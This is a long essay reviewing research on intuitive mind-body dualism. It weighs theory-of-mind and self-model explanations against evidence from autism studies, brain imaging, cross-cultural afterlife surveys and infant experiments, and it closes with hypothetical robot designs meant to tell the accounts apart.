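Berent acknowledges that an association doesn't establish causation, but she finds the agreement between the results on autism and on sex differences striking. The agreement would be more striking if the studies had used different methods, but both compare groups that differ in many ways and rely on the replica and afterlife probes. All the participants in her samples of men and women were native English speakers, and she cautions that results from Western participants can't establish that the link is universal.

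### The dispute over theory of mind in autism

The autism study's argument also depends on autistic people having a weaker theory of mind, which researchers dispute. Kéri (2023), in *Autism and Religion*, describes a meta-analysis of 3,205 autistic and 3,675 non-autistic adults in which the autistic group did worse on every type of task. He also describes a review by Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau, who reject the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. They argue that findings supporting it often fail to replicate and that the tests don't predict how people function in real life. The philosopher LaCroix (2023) also criticises the claim in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*.

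These positions are more compatible than they sound, because autistic adults could do worse on standard tests, on average, without lacking theory of mind, especially if the tests partly measure language. But recent studies also cast doubt on the average difference. In the preregistered study *Investigating visual perspective taking and belief reasoning in autistic adults* (2024), autistic participants made fewer mistakes than non-autistic participants when judging what someone else saw or believed. *Preserved spontaneous mentalizing amid reduced intersubject variability in autism* compared 52 autistic and 52 non-autistic adults as they watched a short animated film in a brain scanner, and found that the autistic adults still spontaneously thought about the characters' minds.

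A modest difference in ability, such as the meta-analysis shows, could be enough for Berent's account, but only if the difference is in the ability that produces dualism. Kéri describes a proposal by Eliane Deschrijver and Colin Palmer that autistic people represent other people's beliefs without difficulty but have trouble detecting when those beliefs conflict with their own. This would explain low scores on stories like Lisa's, since the participant knows that Jacob is swimming. It wouldn't affect how an onlooker explains Anna's reaching for her coffee, because the onlooker knows about the coffee too. An autistic onlooker would explain her movement by her desire and belief, just as others do, and should notice the same clash with intuitive physics. If Deschrijver and Palmer are right, the autism results need a different explanation.

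The "double empathy problem", the proposal that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, raises a similar difficulty. In *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson contrast it with the view that autistic people have a deficit. An autistic woman might do badly on stories about non-autistic characters but understand her autistic friends well. She would still explain behaviour by beliefs and desires every day, which is all Berent's account requires for the clash.

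People with more autistic traits may even attribute minds to more things than others do. In *Anthropomorphic tendencies in autism*, a study of 492 adults, they were more inclined to attribute human qualities to non-human things, even after the researchers accounted for age and sex. Someone who readily attributes feelings to objects has many opportunities for theory of mind to conflict with intuitive physics.

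### Networks that suppress each other

Berent and Sansiveri treat brain imaging as evidence that the two systems conflict. *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains* (Jack, Dawson and colleagues, 2012) starts from an observation about two large brain networks. One becomes more active during most demanding tasks, while the other, the default mode network, becomes less active during them and is relatively active when people rest in a scanner. Many researchers have explained this as competition between attention to the outside world and attention to one's own thoughts and memories.

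Jack and colleagues instead proposed the opposing domains hypothesis, which holds that the networks reflect two incompatible ways of understanding the world, one for minds and one for physical objects. If so, a social problem should activate the default mode network and suppress the other network, even when all the information comes from the outside world.

They scanned 45 students who solved social and mechanical problems, presented as text or video. In one social story, a girl takes sweets from a jar against her mother's orders, feels guilty and puts them back, and the question is whether her mother knows. In one mechanical story, someone driving a snowmobile fires a flare straight up and then brakes, and the question is whether the flare will land in front of the snowmobile. Participants had 20 seconds to read or watch and 7 seconds to answer. In rest periods between problems, they looked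 at a cross.

The rest periods matter because a region can respond more to social than to mechanical problems without either kind suppressing it. Jack and colleagues therefore looked for regions whose activity rose above the resting level for both the text and video versions of one kind of problem and fell below it for both versions of the other. They found such regions in both networks. They also analysed resting scans of 396 other people who had never seen the problems. The regions with opposing activity in these scans closely matched those with opposing activity during the problems (spatial correlations of 0.91 and 0.92).

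These findings are evidence against the explanation based on inward and outward attention. All the problems required attention to the screen and concerned strangers or unfamiliar objects, yet the social ones raised activity in the default mode regions above resting level. The social texts were also longer on average, so they required more visual attention.

Difficulty doesn't explain the findings either, although students answered 82% of the social questions correctly and only 68% of the mechanical ones. Both kinds of problem are harder than rest, so difficulty can't explain why activity in a region rose above its resting level for one kind and fell below it for the other. The difference in activity also remained when the researchers compared the easier mechanical problems with the harder social ones.

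The experiment's social problems involved beliefs, emotions, guilt and conversation all at once, and Jack and colleagues admit that they can't tell which of these suppressed the network for physical reasoning. They theorize that the phenomenal stance, which involves thinking about feelings, suppresses it, while the intentional stance, which people take when they compete or deceive, uses both networks. On this theory, physical reasoning again conflicts with thinking about feelings, whereas in Berent's account it conflicts with reasoning about beliefs and desires.

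Other imaging studies have found the two networks active together. Jack and colleagues describe one in which planning engaged the default mode network alongside part of the network for demanding tasks, and another in which people kept social information in mind and worked with it. In their own data, the suppression of the mechanical network during social problems largely disappeared once the question appeared. They conclude that the networks tend to suppress each other but that task demands can override this.

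Researchers also worry that a common step in the analysis, removing the average signal of the whole brain, can exaggerate the opposition at rest. This step can produce negative correlations between regions that don't inhibit each other. When Jack and colleagues left it out, the opposed areas shrank a lot but did not vanish. The close match with the problem-solving regions comes from this stricter analysis.

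Sue's story includes a hand reaching into a sweet jar, so it bears on the worry that suppression might prevent a clash over Anna's hand. While students read or watched the social problems, activity in the regions they used for mechanical reasoning fell below its resting level, so they probably weren't trying to work out how a hand could move without a push. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers averaged over many stories and reading about a hand is different from seeing one. Berent and Sansiveri cite other studies in which people used shared regions to see bodies and objects.

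### From networks to beliefs

Some researchers infer dualist belief from separate brain networks too quickly, since people also have specialised abilities for numbers and faces without becoming dualists about them. For example, *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* suggests that the tendency to reason dualistically may be "deeply engrained in our brain", because people appear to have separate networks for reasoning about mental states and for processing the body.

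Mutual suppression is a better reason to expect dualist intuitions than separation alone, because it could make the two kinds of thinking hard to combine. Someone who can't keep a brain scan and a pain in mind together may well feel that they don't belong together. But Jack and colleagues did not ask participants about minds and bodies, so the study doesn't show that people with stronger suppression are more dualist.

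They also explain the suppression without appealing to dualism. They think it helps people to treat members of their moral circle differently from objects they can use as they like. A carpenter should consider her apprentice's feelings but shouldn't feel sorry for a plank. Someone could treat people and planks differently while believing both are wholly physical.

Suppression might help with the lack of experiments that manipulate theory of mind. Jack and colleagues describe a study in which solving mathematical problems made people less generous towards someone in distress, so it seems possible to shift how people think for a short time. Researchers could give people social or mechanical puzzles and then ask about the replica. If the social puzzles led to more dualist answers, this would be better evidence of a causal link than any comparison of groups. A null result would be harder to interpret,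 because the two-systems account is mainly about how dualism arises, and an adult's intuition might persist whatever she has just been doing.

The imaging study suggests a second explanation of the autism results. Jack and colleagues cite evidence that autistic people do better than others of the same IQ on some tests of scientific reasoning. Autistic people might give fewer dualist answers because mechanical explanations come to mind more easily for them, even if their theory of mind is no weaker than anyone else's.

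### Whether self-knowledge depends on the same ability

Berent's results link dualism to understanding other people, but they favour the two-systems account over the self-model account only if theory of mind and self-knowledge are separate abilities. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people learn their own beliefs and intentions by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others. In 1999 the psychologists Uta Frith and Francesca Happé suggested that autistic people may have trouble knowing their own minds for the same reason they have trouble understanding other people's.

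*Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural* (2022), published by Berent's university, Northeastern, defines theory of mind as the ability to recognise emotions, desires, beliefs and knowledge in oneself as well as in others. Berent's story test, however, measures only how well people understand others. If one ability serves both purposes, as Graziano also believes about awareness, a low score may indicate a weaker self-model too, and we can't tell from the correlation of 0.24 whether the self-model or the understanding of others matters.

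Evidence is mixed on whether people use a single ability to understand their own minds and other people's. The default mode network is involved in both, but Jack and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 107 imaging studies in which all the social regions suppressed during mechanical reasoning were more active when people made judgments about others than about themselves.

The evidence from autism is no clearer. *The active self in autism* reviews findings of delayed self-recognition and unusual memory for information about oneself, and suggests that these differences may underlie difficulties in understanding others. That would reverse the usual direction by putting self-knowledge first. But Adams et al. (2026) cite a meta-analysis in which autistic and non-autistic people did not differ on questionnaires about noticing their own bodily sensations, although results varied widely between studies.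 Noticing a racing heart, though, may need much less interpretation than knowing what one believes.

Autistic people's own reports of their inner lives would be useful here, but researchers have often neglected them. According to *Autism and the Sensory Disruption of Social Experience*, this is partly because of the idea that autistic people lack access to their own mental states, which would give researchers little reason to ask about them.

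Even if autistic people have a weaker self-model, the self-model account doesn't clearly predict that they would be less dualist. A cruder model leaves out more of the physical machinery, which on Armstrong's version might make the mind seem even less physical. On Graziano's version, dualism depends on what the model contains, such as the sense of something inside that takes hold of things. A person whose model of attention was too sketchy to include this should be less dualist. So the self-model account is consistent with the autism results, but it would have been hard to predict them from it.

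Carruthers thinks that people interpret themselves to find out what they believe or intend, but have more direct access to what they see and feel. If so, weaker theory of mind should affect how people think about their own thoughts but have little effect on how they think about their sensations. This fits the replica results, in which men and women differed over thoughts but not significantly over actions and emotions.

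### Measuring both abilities in the same people

A better study would measure theory of mind, introspection and dualism in the same people. It could measure theory of mind with Berent's stories and the control stories about out-of-date photographs. To measure introspection, researchers could ask people to detect faint dots and rate their confidence after each answer. People with good introspection should be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Researchers could also interrupt people and ask what they were attending to, which is closer to the subject of Graziano's theory.

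The participants would then answer the replica probe about thoughts, desires and sensations, and rate whether science could explain each one. If the two-systems account is right, people who do better with the stories should give more dualist answers about thoughts and desires, even when their introspection is equally good. If the self-model account is right, introspection should predict the answers, particularly about sensations, even among people who are equally good with the stories. Versions of the self-model account differ on whether better introspection makes people more or less dualist, so its proponents would have to choose a prediction beforehand.

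Such a study would need roughly 500 people, more than twice as many as Berent tested, to have an 80% chance of showing that theory of mind predicts dualism better than introspection does. This estimate assumes that theory of mind correlates at 0.24 with dualism and at 0.5 with introspection, and that introspection has no effect of its own. Introspection would still correlate at about 0.12 with dualism because of its correlation with theory of mind. If theory of mind and introspection were correlated much more strongly than 0.5, even 500 people would not be enough to separate them, and it would become more plausible that they are a single ability.

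## How widely dualist intuitions are shared, across cultures and ages

The two-systems account and the self-model account both assume that people everywhere share a dualist intuition. But most experiments on this intuition have tested adults in Western countries, who grow up hearing about souls. If the intuition were limited to these adults, a theory of how all human minds work would be the wrong kind of explanation for it.

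### Penny and the cake

Asking people in different cultures about "the mind" is hard because their languages may have no matching word. *Developmental and Cross-Cultural Evidence for Intuitive Dualism* (Chudek, McNamara and colleagues, including Bloom, 2013) reports a study that used a cartoon instead. The researchers showed it to 180 children aged 2 to 10 in Vancouver, and to 42 children and 38 adults from two villages on Yasawa, a remote Fijian island with no reliable electricity and very little television.

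The main character is a pentagon. The experimenter says "This is Penny, she really likes cake", and the pentagon looks at a cake, moves to it and seems to take a bite. In the last scene, a wall blocks her way, and the gap in it is too small for her. She gives up and stops moving. A moment later, a small triangle nearby comes to life, looks towards the cake and goes through the gap. The experimenter then asks the participant to point to Penny. Participants who point to the triangle seem to think Penny has changed bodies.

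About 10% of participants pointed to the triangle when the pentagon moved away from it before stopping, compared with about 70% when the pentagon moved towards the triangle and its eyes vanished and then reappeared on the triangle. In an earlier scene, where nothing suggested a switch, 4.4% pointed to the wrong thing. Among the Canadian children, transferring the eyes raised the odds of a body-switching answer about eightfold, but transferring a bow tie made no significant difference.

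Older participants were no more likely than younger ones to see a switch. Fijians saw one more often than Canadians, and among the Fijians each extra year of formal schooling lowered the odds by about 20%. These two differences are good evidence against the idea that people get their dualism from Descartes and the Western tradition, because in that case Canadians and Fijians with more schooling should have seen a switch more often.

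The Fijians may, however, have learned dualism from their own traditions, since ancestor gods, spirits and witchcraft are a regular part of village life on Yasawa. The youngest Canadian children are probably better evidence of an untaught intuition.

It's also unclear whether pointing to the triangle requires the idea of a separate mind. Eyes are part of a body, so participants may have decided that Penny was wherever her eyes were. The bow tie doesn't rule this out, because it is only clothing. In the versions where the eyes didn't move, most participants kept pointing to the pentagon. And people who can follow a body swap in a story may not think of minds as separate the rest of the time.

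### What people say about the dead

Barrett and colleagues similarly distinguish what people can imagine from what they assume by default. Although knowledge and desires ranked above bodily states, most people gave mostly non-dualist answers to the afterlife questions. The researchers conclude that people can think in dualist terms, but that by default they judge that mental states end when the body dies, a view the researchers call intuitive materialism.

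A much larger study found the same combination. Hoogeveen, Altay and colleagues, in *Does She Still Love and Feel Hungry?*, told 10,195 adults in 24 countries about Bill, whose grandmother falls ill and dies. In one version of the story, a doctor tells Bill that she is dead. In the other, a priest or similar figure tells him that she is with God. Participants then answered six yes-or-no questions about her, and 59% said that she still loves Bill, 42% that she still wants to talk to him and 42% that she still knows his favourite food. Fewer thought that she could hear his voice (33%), had a functioning brain (11%) or could be hungry (5%).

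In every country, people said yes more often to the three mental states than to the three bodily ones (the researchers counted hearing as bodily). But 39% of participants said no to everything, and this was the most common response in 19 of the 24 countries. The exceptions were China, India, Japan, Romania and Singapore.

People could have a dualist intuition despite the low level of yes answers, since someone who has accepted that death is final would say no whatever her intuitions were. The relationship between the answers and people's stated beliefs is harder for a defender of intuitive dualism to explain. If the intuition came first and religions built on it, many people who reject an afterlife should still say that at least one of the six states continues after death. Only 5.8% of participants did this, while 19.4% said they believed in an afterlife at least somewhat and then denied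 that any of the states continued. Hoogeveen and colleagues consider this a problem for intuitive dualism, though they add that some of the 19.4% may have answered carelessly or may believe that only a few people reach heaven.

The results also raise doubts about what afterlife questions measure. Participants chose between pictures of two circles, representing mind and body, that overlapped to different degrees. Their choices didn't predict how much more often they said that mental states continue after death than that bodily states do. Participants were also much more likely to say that love continues than that knowledge does, although Berent's participants find emotions more bodily than thoughts. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that it may feel harsh to say that a grandmother no longer loves her grandson. If so, some yes answers come from kindness or loyalty rather than from a view about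 minds. They propose asking whether anger and jealousy continue too.

Studies of children conflict on whether the belief comes early. Bering and Bjorklund's young Americans said that the dead mouse still loved its mother. But in *Understanding mortality and the life of the ancestors*, Astuti and Harris (2008) found that seven-year-olds in rural Madagascar consistently said that both bodily and mental processes stop at death, while five-year-olds had no systematic view. Astuti and Harris think children there develop both a biological idea of death and a religious one, in which death begins a new spiritual existence. This is roughly what one would expect if people learn about the afterlife from those around them.

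### Gods and spirits with bodies

Mitch Hodge argued in 2008 that people around the world imagine the dead with bodies, as in the *Odyssey* and the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, where the dead do normal physical things. In Cognition and Culture's *Mind-Body Dualism as Applied to Supernatural Agents*, he says he can't picture the elephant-headed Hindu god Ganesh without a body. He accepts that people can think dualistically but denies that they do so intuitively. Cognition and Culture's *Are humans intuitive dualists?* doubts that ideas of the afterlife are such strong evidence against intuitive dualism. That seems right, because it is hard to paint a soul with no body, or to tell a story in which nobody does anything physical.

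Experiments on how people think about gods are better evidence. *Religion as a Testing Ground for Cognitive Science* (Shtulman, 2022) describes a study in which adults judged whether God has various human properties. Finns attributed 22% of the bodily properties to God, Americans 35% and Hindus in India 60%. Children attribute more human properties to God than their parents do. They usually draw God as an ordinary man, while adolescents draw something more symbolic, such as a beam of light.

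He and his colleagues also compared Hindu and Muslim children in India, who hear about embodied gods such as Ganesh and about Allah, whom Muslims describe abstractly. Children of all ages gave Ganesh a body, but older children attributed fewer human properties to Allah than younger children did, especially if they were Muslim. If children started out thinking of gods as pure minds, their ideas about the Hindu gods should have changed most instead.

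The belief that God has a body also seems to survive religious teaching. Shtulman describes a 2017 experiment in which Michael Barlev and colleagues asked people to judge statements about God as quickly as possible. Participants were slower and less accurate on "God can occupy the space inside a boulder" than on "God can occupy the space inside a church". Both statements are true of a God who is everywhere, but only the second would be true of a person. *The Embodied God* (Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues, 2019) found that intuitions about physical bodies also interfere with Christians' beliefs about Jesus and the Holy Spirit.

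Barlev and Shtulman (2021), in *Minds, bodies, spirits, and gods*, make a general case against intuitive dualism. They think that people understand each other as minds and bodies together from the start, and that a mind without a body is counterintuitive, so each tradition has to teach the idea. This would explain why children imagine gods with bodies and why adults can't entirely stop doing so.

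However, people can expect every mind to have a body without thinking that the mind is part of the body, just as a child may expect every driver to have a car without thinking that the driver is part of the car. The findings about gods therefore count more against Bloom's explanation of religion, in which the idea of bodiless spirits comes naturally, than against the idea that people see minds and bodies as separate things.

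Berent replies that people's idea of themselves is mixed, or "chimeric", so evidence of embodied thinking is compatible with dualism. Barlev and Shtulman also think that embodied and disembodied ideas coexist in adults, but they disagree with Berent about which idea people have to learn.

### Do babies think people are solid?

Babies look longer at events that surprise them, so researchers can use looking time to measure what they expect. Kuhlmeier, Bloom and Wynn (2004) used this method with five-month-olds. When a block seemed to get from one place to another without crossing the space between, the infants expected there to be two blocks. When a person seemed to do the same, the infants looked equally long at one person and at two. The researchers concluded that young infants understand objects and humans in separate ways, and don't readily see people as material things.

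Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2006), in *Five-month-old infants know humans are solid, like inanimate objects*, tested this conclusion with solidity, the principle that solid things can't pass through each other. Until they lost interest, babies watched either a toy train or a live human hand slide along a track, behind a small panel and out the other side. The experimenters then added a wall whose top showed above the panel. The wall either stopped short of the track or blocked it, in which case the hand or train seemed to go straight through the wall.

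The 18 babies who saw the train looked at the impossible event for 12.3 seconds on average and at the possible one for 8.7. The 16 who saw the hand looked for 11.7 and 8.5 seconds. So five-month-olds seem to expect a hand to be solid. It is less certain that they expect this as strongly as they do for a train, because with so few babies, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects runs from about −4 to +5 seconds, which is wider than either effect.

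Saxe and colleagues give a plausible explanation of the earlier result. Babies often see someone leave by one door and come back by another, so a person who reappears somewhere unexpected may have taken a hidden route. But babies never see people walk through walls. Their experiment left no room for a detour, so the babies had to treat the hand as either solid or not. Moore, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Infants Perceive Human Point-Light Displays as Solid Forms*, also concluded that infants see the human body as solid, using displays in which points of light represent a person's body.

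If these results are right, Bloom was wrong to suggest that infants don't apply the rules for objects to people. This removes a difficulty for Berent's version of the two-systems account, which depends on people seeing a moving hand as a solid object.

But the clash also requires people to expect that a hand can't move without a push. Saxe and colleagues cite studies showing that infants don't apply this rule to humans. A baby who thinks people are solid things that can start moving by themselves wouldn't be puzzled when Anna reaches for her cup. Berent could say that this exemption is how infants resolve the clash, but infants exempt the whole person, including the hand, which isn't the same as deciding that the person has a non-physical part.

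Saxe and colleagues add that separate systems needn't keep people and objects apart, because several detectors could run at once and identify the same thing as a face, an agent and a solid object. The labels would exclude each other only if the systems inhibited one another. Brain scans by Jack and colleagues suggest that this happens in adults during some tasks. Saxe and colleagues suggest that infants may easily see that people are both agents and objects, and that the hard part, even for adults, is understanding how they can be both.

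### Dualism in people who deny it

Berent and Sansiveri think dualism can be widespread even though many people deny it, because it works automatically. They compare it to what the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls an alief, such as the disgust people feel at rubber vomit even when they know it is rubber.

Their word-sorting study consisted of five experiments with 32 to 80 participants each, mostly students. The second used emotions such as fear and happiness instead of thoughts, and the label "object" again helped people sort body words but not mind words. Twenty raters then placed "stuff" well towards the material end of a scale and "airy" towards the ethereal end. The rating of "stuff" explained why that label had not helped with mind words even if people were dualists. The last three experiments compared "solid" with "airy". "Solid" made people more accurate with body words, and "airy"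 made them faster and more accurate with mind words. The final experiment, whose design the researchers had registered in advance, replicated this with 80 people.

In the last two experiments, participants also rated 27 statements about mind and body and 19 about the afterlife from 1 to 5. Sixteen people in one experiment and 28 in the other averaged below the neutral point of 3 on both sets. They too sorted mind words more accurately with "airy" than with "solid", but only the group of 28 was also faster.

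Berent and Sansiveri call the 16 participants "staunch" physicalists, which is too strong. These participants averaged 2.65 on the mind-body statements and the larger group averaged 2.77, so both groups leaned slightly towards physicalism. The experiments show that mild doubts about dualism don't remove the association, but they show little about people who firmly reject dualism.

The association may also have little to do with minds. The mind words were "knowledge", "belief", "idea" and "opinion", which all name abstract things. An easy control would be to test whether people also sort other abstract words, such as "price" and "holiday", more easily with "airy". If they did, the experiments would have shown only that abstract things seem less solid than hands, which isn't dualism.

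The participants were mostly students at an American university, so the results concern how deep the intuition goes rather than how widely people share it. Berent and Sansiveri's idea that automatic dualism lies behind materialist answers could be tested among the Shuar of Ecuador, one of the populations in Barrett and colleagues' study, who typically say that everything stops at death. If the idea is right, the Shuar should still show the association on a version of the task in their own language.

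### Learning dualism from other people

Much of the variation between people and countries is what one would expect if children simply learned dualism from the people who raise them. In the 24-country study, the most religious participants were an estimated 43 percentage points more likely to say yes to mental states than to bodily ones, compared with 17 points for the least religious. Participants also said yes more often when the story had a priest in it rather than a doctor. According to Pew Research Center's *Beliefs about the afterlife*, adults in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa are among the most likely to believe explicitly in life after death, and Europeans are among the least likely.

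Other results are harder to interpret. In countries where people see religion as more of a norm, the gap between mental and bodily states was, if anything, smaller. Participants in China said yes to many of the questions, although less than 20% of the population has a religious affiliation. But Hoogeveen and colleagues note that over 70% of Chinese people take part in ancestor worship, so surveys of religion may miss the relevant teaching. They also describe a study by Rachel Watson-Jones and colleagues on an island in Vanuatu, where a religious story mainly increased the belief that *bodily* processes continue. A local doctrine could have this effect, but one would not expect it from a universal tendency to detach the mind.

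Berent objects that learning alone doesn't explain why dualism appears in so many cultures, but some of her evidence doesn't directly test for dualism. In *Similarities and differences in concepts of mental life among adults and children*, Weisman, Legare and colleagues asked 711 adults and 693 children in the USA, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu questions such as whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. They found common patterns in how people in all five countries group mental abilities. But people can put memory and hunger in separate groups without thinking that memory could exist without a body.

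Her objection still has some force. If every society teaches something like dualism, there is probably a reason so many came up with it. But all societies have to deal with death, dreams and absent relatives, and similar experiences could lead to similar ideas. Language models can pick up a dualist pattern from text, so the text must contain one, but this doesn't show how it got there.

Cultural learning is also compatible with the two-systems account. Having separate systems could make stories about spirits easy to believe and remember, while the stories children hear depend on their culture. On this combined view, a person might never become a dualist without being taught, but the systems would still explain why people accept and remember the teaching.

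### Dualism as a social signal

Mazor explains the spread of dualism by what people gain from expressing it. He starts from three intuitions: that experience can't be reduced to brain activity, that one could have been someone else, and that one's choices are more than electrical and chemical events. Each supports a part of morality. People care about others because they think others feel, they judge fairness by imagining themselves in other people's places, and they hold people responsible for what they freely choose. Someone who denies all three intuitions may therefore seem cold and untrustworthy.

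Mazor proposes that dualism is common because people prefer dualists as friends and partners, which makes it an advantage to look like one. He argues that the best way to convince others that one holds a belief is to hold it, so people deceive themselves. He borrows an example from Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson, who argue that people think they laugh because things are funny, when much laughter shows allegiance to a boss or a group. The signal works partly because people don't know they are sending it. Mazor rejects the explanation that groups of dualists did better because they cooperated, since a physicalist born into such a group could exploit the others and leave more descendants.

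The proposal explains why people care so much about whether an animal or a machine is conscious, which neither Bloom's account nor Graziano's explains very well. Mazor also thinks it is compatible with both. But the evidence for it is limited. Some studies link dualism or belief in free will to helping others, but Mazor points out that these studies rely on people's own reports of how helpful they would be, and those reports may themselves be signals. He and Lucius Caviola are testing some of the predictions.

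Young children are a difficulty for Mazor's account, because it's hard to see what five- and six-year-olds would gain by doubting that a copied hamster has the original's memories. They might have picked up the belief from adults who do gain from it, but then the children's dualism would come from cultural learning. Mazor also writes that dualist beliefs are "as universal as beliefs get". This is doubtful, at least for the afterlife, since many people think that everything stops at death.

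### What would favour each explanation

People in most places seem to find it easier to imagine love or knowledge without a body than to imagine hunger without one, but they don't all believe that minds can actually exist without bodies. An explanation of intuitive dualism should account for the shared pattern and for why only some people go on to form the belief.

The two-systems account predicts that the ranking appears early, before children have learned much doctrine, and that it is weaker where people rely less on beliefs and desires to explain behaviour. The Yasawan villagers don't openly discuss other people's minds, yet they saw more body switches than the Canadians did. This counts against the account if the villagers avoid the subject because they rely less on beliefs and desires to explain behaviour, but they may avoid it only out of politeness.

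Cross-cultural research has hardly tested the self-model account, because the studies ask participants about Penny, Bill's grandmother or God, and not about themselves. The account's defenders should expect people in every culture to find it hard to think of their own seeing or pain as physical, however they answer questions about the dead. Children should start to have this difficulty at about the age when they can report what they notice, whatever their parents believe.

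If children learn dualism from their culture, they should become more dualist with age, and their beliefs should follow local teaching. Children's ideas about death in Madagascar and about Allah in India fit this fairly well, but both studies covered subjects that adults explicitly teach. The strongest support would be the same pattern on a test that doesn't mention souls or gods. Chudek and colleagues used a cartoon as such a test, and answers did not become more dualist with age.

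If Mazor is right, people should give more dualist answers when others are watching, and most of all in communities that distrust physicalists. Researchers could test this by questioning one group anonymously and another in front of an audience. Asking about the copied hamster would work better than asking about Bill's grandmother, because politeness gives people a reason to say that a grandmother still loves her grandson, but not that a copied hamster has forgotten its sister.

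## What each account predicts about artificial systems

Theory of mind and self-knowledge may be a single ability in people. If so, no study of people could show which of them dualism depends on. Engineers can give a machine one without the other, and the two-systems and self-model accounts should make different predictions about such a machine.

Jack and colleagues predict that the robot René would be inclined to dualism, and Graziano and Webb have described how to build a machine with awareness. But the defenders of the two accounts don't seem to have worked out what would happen in a machine with only one of René's abilities. Most of the predictions that follow are therefore inferences from the mechanisms, and Bloom, Berent or Graziano might reject some of them.

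We also need to specify what would count as a dualist judgment in a machine. Chalmers suggests describing such judgments without mentioning consciousness, for example as "I know something about myself directly, and it is hard to explain in physical terms". He thinks even zombies might make such judgments. So a robot shares the intuition if it tends to give such answers, whether or not it has any experience.

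### Four designs

Four hypothetical robots all have intuitive physics, so they can track solid objects and predict how they will move. The plain robot has nothing else. The social robot also has a separate system that explains other agents' behaviour by their beliefs and desires, but it keeps no record of its own perception. The self-modelling robot keeps a simple record of its own states, like the robot with the red square, but has no system for explaining other agents' behaviour. The combined robot, like René, has both the system and the record.

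The table uses Berent's version of the two-systems account, in which theory of mind conflicts with the rule that objects move only on contact. For the self-model account, it uses Graziano's version and adds that the robot treats its record of itself as complete.

| Robot | Two-systems account: other agents' minds | Two-systems account: its own mind | Self-model account: other agents' minds | Self-model account: its own mind |
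| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Doesn't recognise any | No view | Doesn't recognise any | No view |
| Social | Not physical | Not physical, if it applies its social system to itself | Has beliefs and desires, with no reason to call them non-physical | No view of its own seeing |
| Self-modelling | Doesn't recognise any | No reason to call it non-physical | No view, unless it extends its picture of itself to others | Not physical |
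| Combined | Not physical | Not physical | Not physical, if it extends its picture of itself to others | Not physical |

The two accounts make nearly the same predictions for the combined robot, which is the one people resemble. The social and self-modelling robots are therefore more useful for comparing the accounts. The plain robot is a control, because neither account gives a reason to expect it to be a dualist.

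A social robot may have a view of its own mind even if it has no self-model. Chalmers (2019) points out in *The Language of Mind* that an AI that leaves itself out of its model of the world may still need words like "believe" to talk about others. It could then apply those words to itself from the outside, just as it applies them to other people.

Two of the predictions depend on which version of an account is right. On Jack and colleagues' version of the two-systems account, the self-modelling robot should be a dualist about itself, since it is the same as René except that there are no other robots around. Graziano thinks people use the same model for their own awareness and for other people's. If the social robot used that kind of simplified model to represent what Anna notices, Graziano could say that the robot had an attention schema after all. To keep the designs distinct, its designers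 would have to let it work out what Anna knows in some other way, such as from whether anything blocked her view.

### Anna lifts a cup

Suppose the social robot watches Anna lift a cup of coffee, and a visitor asks it what moved her arm. Its object system can explain that the cup rose because a hand was holding it, but not why the arm rose. So the robot gives the cause its social system supplies, that Anna wanted coffee.

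The visitor then asks what Anna's desire is made of. The robot's list of objects gives each one a size and a place, and the desire isn't on it. Berent's version predicts that the robot will conclude that the desire isn't physical, although it could instead assume that Anna has a hidden motor in her shoulder, as people do with wind-up toys. Which it concludes would depend on how readily its system for objects accepts hidden parts, and designers would have to set that themselves or let the robot learn it.

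When the visitor asks what the robot's own seeing is made of, the robot has a description of the cup but no record of having seen it. It may have learned that agents find out about cups when their eyes or cameras point at them, and so answer that it sees with its camera. The two-systems account predicts that the robot will be more of a dualist about its knowledge that the cup is there than about its seeing, because it attributes knowledge to itself in the same way as it attributes beliefs to Anna.

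The self-modelling robot can't explain why Anna's arm moved either, but it can't appeal to her beliefs or desires instead. It says that it doesn't know what moved the arm, or guesses that something inside her pushed it. It might learn that arms often move towards cups, which would let it predict the movement without explaining it. Because it has only one kind of explanation, it doesn't face a conflict between two kinds.

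When asked about its own seeing, the self-modelling robot has only a single relation to look up, like the robot with the red square. It treats that record as complete, so it answers that its seeing isn't made of anything. It can't say whether Anna sees the cup unless it assumes that she is like itself. It is therefore a dualist about itself, whereas the social robot is mainly a dualist about Anna.

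### What the predictions depend on

Berent's version needs a system for objects that includes the contact rule, and many machines wouldn't have one. A program that learned physics from ordinary videos would see cars, dogs and people start moving without a push. It would probably learn that some solid things can do this, so Anna's arm wouldn't break any rule. Designers could write the rule in by hand, or train the robot only on blocks and balls before it encountered any agents. Jack and colleagues' version relies on the lack of translation between the systems, so it doesn't need the rule. Removing the rule should end the social robot's dualism if Berent is right, but make little difference if Jack and colleagues are.

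On either version of the two-systems account, a single model that covers bodies and minds should weaken dualism. Suppose a robot represents Anna's desire for coffee as a state of her body, which pushes on her arm much as a spring would. The robot can then give a physical explanation of the movement that includes her desire. Many AI systems consist of one large network, but they could still have separate systems for objects and minds, because one network can develop separate parts for separate jobs. Engineers would have to check, for example by disabling whatever the network uses to predict people and seeing whether its predictions about blocks get worse. Having a single model matters less on the self-model account, because a robot with one model of everything around it could still have a crude record of its own seeing.

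A self-model with access to its own mechanism should not produce dualism. If the robot can look up the numbers, edges and strengthened signals behind its seeing, it can answer that its seeing consists of those. This information has to be in terms that the robot also uses for objects, since more detail in other terms would not help René. It also has to reach the system that produces the robot's reports about itself. A robot that had only read its own engineering manual could still have the dualist intuition, as a neuroscientist can despite knowing a lot about brains.

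### Chalmers's early claim

Chalmers began with a much broader prediction. In a paper he wrote in 1987 as a mathematics student at Oxford, he argued that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and be puzzled about consciousness. He concluded that any convincing theory must allow machines to be conscious. On his website page *very old papers*, he says the paper contains "a (sort of) argument against the possibility of zombies". Chalmers (2009) recalls the idea in *Mind and Consciousness* as being that intelligent creatures without consciousness would inevitably talk about it anyway.

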